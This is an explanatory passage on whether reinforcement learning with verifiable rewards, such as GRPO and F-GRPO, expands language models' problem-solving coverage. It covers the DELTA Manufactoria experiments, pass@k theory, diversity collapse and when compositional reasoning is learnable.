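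A more direct test is to build a task on which the base model never succeeds. Sun and colleagues did this with DELTA, a collection of artificial programming problems. Some come from Manufactoria, an old computer game in which the player builds a factory that sorts robots by the coloured tape they carry. The researchers invented a new text language for the factories, so no model could have seen programs in it during pretraining. In one family of problems, the factory must accept any robot whose tape contains a given pattern, such as green, green, red, blue, blue.

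Qwen3-4B-Instruct failed all of these test problems even with 128 attempts at each. Ordinary GRPO made no progress, as expected when every reward is zero. Sun and colleagues then trained in two stages:

1. They rewarded each program for the share of test cases it passed. This reward levelled off after about 100 steps, with fewer than one program in 10,000 passing every test.
2. They switched to rewarding only programs that passed every test. For about 450 steps the success rate stayed below 1%, then it suddenly climbed to nearly 100%.

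The final model solved all 100 test problems. This is much better evidence of new ability than a gain of a few points in pass@k, because the task was new and the model went from solving nothing to solving almost everything.

The original hit rate may not have been exactly zero, because 12,800 failures (128 attempts at each of 100 problems) still allow an average of about one in 4,000. The second stage also needed some successes to learn from. At 768 rollouts per step, even a hit rate of one in 10,000 would have supplied about 35 correct programs in 450 steps. Partial credit seems to have trained the model until it could find a full solution by chance, and reinforcement learning then made that solution common.

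The recipe did not work everywhere. On a harder Manufactoria family, the model learned to pass more test cases but never produced a complete solution. Training first on an easier family worked in place of partial credit when that family also involved matching patterns. It failed when the easier family involved reading the colours as binary numbers, even though the two easier families were about equally difficult.

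Sun and colleagues also tested how far such learning carries over, using programs that simulate a ball bouncing in a box. After training separately on features such as rotating boxes, moving boxes and gravity, the model solved several new combinations of them 60–70% of the time, up from almost never before training. On the hardest versions of the features it had practised, it succeeded less than 10% of the time. Its success rate stayed near zero on problems that needed a different kind of solution, such as recognising that a ball's path repeats exactly.

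Training on one subject can also expand coverage in another. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B-Base on mathematics and tested it on BoxNet, a puzzle from a different collection. The model's pass@1 rose from 3.8% to 9.9% and its pass@1,024 from 34% to 51%. On the 2024 AIME, the same training raised pass@1 but lowered coverage.

They also sorted solutions by strategy, such as exhaustive search or binary search. Across 240 questions, the trained model used an average of 2.66 strategies per question, compared with the base model's 3.24. Yet 12.7% of its responses used a strategy that did not appear in any of the base model's 16 responses to the same question. Some of those strategies were probably rare in the base model rather than absent, since a strategy it uses 5% of the time has a 44% chance of not appearing in 16 responses.

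Training may add more ability to agents that search for information. *KARL* (2026) reports that a trained search agent did better with two attempts than its base model did with 16. However, the base models in Yue and colleagues' experiments often needed more than 16 attempts to catch up with the trained ones. *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026) found that reinforcement learning did not enable models to solve new pure reasoning problems, but did enable them to solve some new questions where the result of one search determines the next. Supervised training on matched data reduced the number of those questions the model could solve.

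### When the base model wins and when the trained one does

Cheng and colleagues prove conditions under which each model must outperform the other at a fixed number of attempts $N$. In their mathematical model, a language model picks a strategy from a fixed library and then carries it out. Reinforcement learning favours the strategies that worked on the training problems most similar to the new one, and suppresses the rest. For the coverage result, they assume a response succeeds whenever its strategy is valid.

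The result depends on a share $\alpha$ of the test problems:

- The *base model* wins by more than $\alpha/2$ if training removes every valid strategy on at least a share $\alpha$ of the problems, and the base model's hit rate is at or below $\ln(4/\alpha)/N$ on at most a share $\alpha/4$.
- The *trained model* wins by more than $\alpha/4$ if the base model's hit rate is at most $1/(4N)$ on at least a share $\alpha$ of the problems, and the trained model's hit rate is at or below $\ln(4/\alpha)/N$ on at most a share $\alpha/4$.

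If the base model's hit rate $p$ on a problem is above $\ln(4/\alpha)/N$, the probability that all $N$ attempts fail is at most $e^{-Np}$, which is less than $\alpha/4$. Even with the few problems below that threshold, the base model's pass@N is more than $1-\alpha/2$. The trained model never solves a share $\alpha$ of the problems, so its pass@N is at most $1-\alpha$.

With 1,000 attempts and $\alpha = 20\%$, the thresholds are hit rates of 0.3% and 0.025%. The base model scores more than ten points higher if training makes a fifth of the problems unsolvable and the base model has a hit rate above 0.3% on at least 95% of all the problems. The trained model scores more than five points higher if the base model has a hit rate of 0.025% or less on a fifth of the problems and training raises the hit rate above 0.3% on all but 5% of the problems.

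This explains why the same training can have opposite effects on different benchmarks. On familiar mathematics, the base model already solves most problems within 1,000 attempts, so coverage can fall much more than it can rise. On BoxNet, it fails most problems even with 1,024 attempts, so coverage can rise much further. The theory also implies that training can raise pass@k at large $k$ without adding a new strategy, by making a very rare one more common.

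### How group updates lose rare solutions

A GRPO update can reinforce only the correct solutions that appear in its group. Suppose a model solves a problem by a common route in 24% of its rollouts and by a rare route in 1%. If a group contains both successes and failures but no example of the rare route, the update does not reinforce that route.

Plyusov, Gorbatovski and colleagues (2026), in *F-GRPO*, calculate how often this happens. For a hit rate $p$, a rare route with probability $\tau$ and groups of $G$ rollouts, the chance is

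$$(1-\tau)^G-(p-\tau)^G-(1-p)^G.$$

The first term is the chance that the rare route doesn't appear. The other two remove the groups that are entirely correct or entirely wrong, which cause no update. In the example, the chance of an update without the rare route is 36% for groups of 2, 82% for groups of 8, 72% for groups of 32 and less than 1% for groups of 512. Very small groups often cause no update and very large ones usually include the rare route, so the risk is highest at sizes in between. Since a model's probabilities add up to one, reinforcing the common route can make the rare one rarer even while the overall hit rate rises.

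Much of this reinforcement brings no benefit at large $k$. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) point out in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* that a problem solved in one of eight rollouts has an estimated success rate of 12.5%, which already puts pass@256 at almost exactly 1. More training on the problem can't raise pass@256 but can still crowd out other solutions. When they trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B for 20 passes through a mathematics dataset, the last 15 passes raised average pass@1 on two harder benchmarks only from 37.3% to 37.7% and lowered pass@256 from 75.2% to 70.6%.

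When Chen and colleagues updated the model only on problems with no success in eight rollouts, pass@256 rose above the base model's on difficult benchmarks. Ordinary GRPO can't learn from these problems because it gets no signal when every rollout fails. After ordinary training, the model solved some problems that the base model had failed 256 times, but it failed a larger number that the base model had solved. Chance explains some of the changes in both directions, since a model with a hit rate of about 1% on a problem can still fail it 256 times.

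F-GRPO is a simple repair. It multiplies every advantage in a group by

$$\left(1-\frac{c}{G}\right)^{\gamma},$$

where $c$ is the number of correct rollouts and $\gamma$ is usually 0.5. In a group of eight, this leaves 94% of the update when one rollout is correct but only 35% when seven are. The model therefore spends less of its training on problems it already solves.

The table gives Plyusov and colleagues' averages over six mathematics benchmarks for Qwen2.5-7B.

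| Training | pass@1 | pass@256 |
|---|---:|---:|
| None | 10.9% | 70.5% |
| GRPO, groups of 2 | 36.2% | 75.0% |
| GRPO, groups of 8 | 37.3% | 64.1% |
| GRPO, groups of 32 | 39.2% | 70.1% |
| F-GRPO, groups of 8 | 38.6% | 70.3% |

With groups of eight, F-GRPO recovered the coverage that ordinary GRPO had lost, and it matched groups of 32 on pass@256 with a quarter of the rollouts. But it only brought the model back to where it started, and on tasks outside mathematics its pass@256 was still 63.3%, compared with 70.7% for the base model. Groups of two did better than the base model on both mathematics measures, so training on outcomes doesn't always reduce coverage.

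Coverage can fall even when the model has no alternative solutions to lose. In a maze experiment where only one path per maze counted as correct, pass@k at large $k$ still fell during training because improving on some mazes made the model worse at others. F-GRPO reduced this loss too.

### Which combinations of steps a model can learn

A model that already has the individual steps may still have to learn how to combine them. Barzilai, Wolf and Basri (2026), in *When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?*, study a model that chooses one operation at each step and receives a verdict only on the final answer. What matters is whether choosing the right operation at a step makes success more likely. They measure this with the ratio

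$$\rho = \frac{P(\text{success}\mid\text{the model chooses this operation})}{P(\text{success}\mid\text{the model chooses another})}.$$

The average update is proportional to $1-1/\rho$, so training reinforces an operation when $\rho$ is above 1 and suppresses it when $\rho$ is below 1. If $\rho$ is at least $1+a$ for the right operation at every step and below 1 for the wrong ones, the model learns the whole combination. The number of training iterations needed grows roughly with the square of the number of steps, instead of exponentially.

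This condition holds when a partly correct solution has a better chance of succeeding than a worse one. Suppose the model sometimes recovers from its mistakes, so each wrong step only halves the chance of a correct final answer. Then $\rho = 2$ at every step, however long the solution is.

Parity is a case where the condition almost fails. The input is a row of $d$ numbers, each 1 or −1, and the answer is the product of a hidden subset of them. At each number, the model decides whether to include it. If it gets even one decision wrong, its answer is still right half the time, no matter how many other decisions were correct. A model that starts by choosing at random therefore has

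$$\rho = \frac{\tfrac12+2^{-d}}{\tfrac12} = 1+\frac{1}{2^{d-1}},$$

since the right choice at one position helps only if all the other choices are right too. With 20 numbers, the advantage is about one part in 524,000.

The hit rate in this example is slightly above 50%, so nearly every group contains both successes and failures, yet the model learns almost nothing from them. A high hit rate therefore does not guarantee a useful signal. Partial credit may have helped in DELTA for the same reason, by giving the model an advantage for getting some steps right.

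What a model learns in training can also depend on where it starts. In another example, a model makes two choices. If both are right it always succeeds, if both are wrong it succeeds half the time, and if only one is right it fails. Let $q$ be the initial probability that each choice is right. A right choice leads to success with probability $q$, and a wrong one with probability $(1-q)/2$. When $q$ is above one third, right choices succeed more often, and training leads to perfect accuracy. When $q$ is below one third, the model learns to get both choices wrong every time, and accuracy settles at 50%.

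These results are about combining operations the model already has. Barzilai and colleagues assume that pretraining supplied the operations and that reinforcement learning only changes which ones the model chooses. Under this assumption, a model can still learn to solve problems it almost never solved before, as long as correct intermediate steps raise its chance of success.

### What the 2026 proofs say about training

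AI systems proved long-open conjectures in 2026. OpenAI's October proof of the Unique Games Conjecture came with a Lean certificate, which rules out a lucky final answer or a lenient judge. Current AI systems can solve problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for decades, whatever pass@k comparisons show about small open models.

The proofs alone don't show which part of training supplied this ability. The necessary ideas might have come from pretraining, with reinforcement learning making the model more likely to combine them. Reinforcement learning might instead have taught strategies that the pretrained model would never have used. A long search during the attempt might also have found a proof that the model would very rarely write. A single success doesn't show how often either the pretrained model or the finished model would succeed.

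At hit rates this low, whether training added ability or only reliability also depends largely on budget. Suppose the pretrained model had a one-in-a-billion chance of writing a certain proof, and training raised this to one in 100. With rollouts of 20,000 tokens at $1 per million tokens, the average cost of a proof would fall from $20 million to $2. In theory this is only a gain in reliability, even though the proof was unaffordable before training and cheap afterward.

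To find out what each stage of training contributed, a laboratory would have to run the pretrained model and the fully trained one on the same problems, with the same tools, token limits and number of attempts, and check every proof in Lean. On a famous conjecture, the pretrained model would probably fail every attempt anyone could pay for, so the comparison needs easier problems that both models sometimes solve. The laboratory could also change the pretraining data and repeat the reinforcement learning. *Primitives and Paths* (2026) describes earlier experiments of this kind, in which changing the mix of pretraining data changed which behaviours reinforcement learning amplified.
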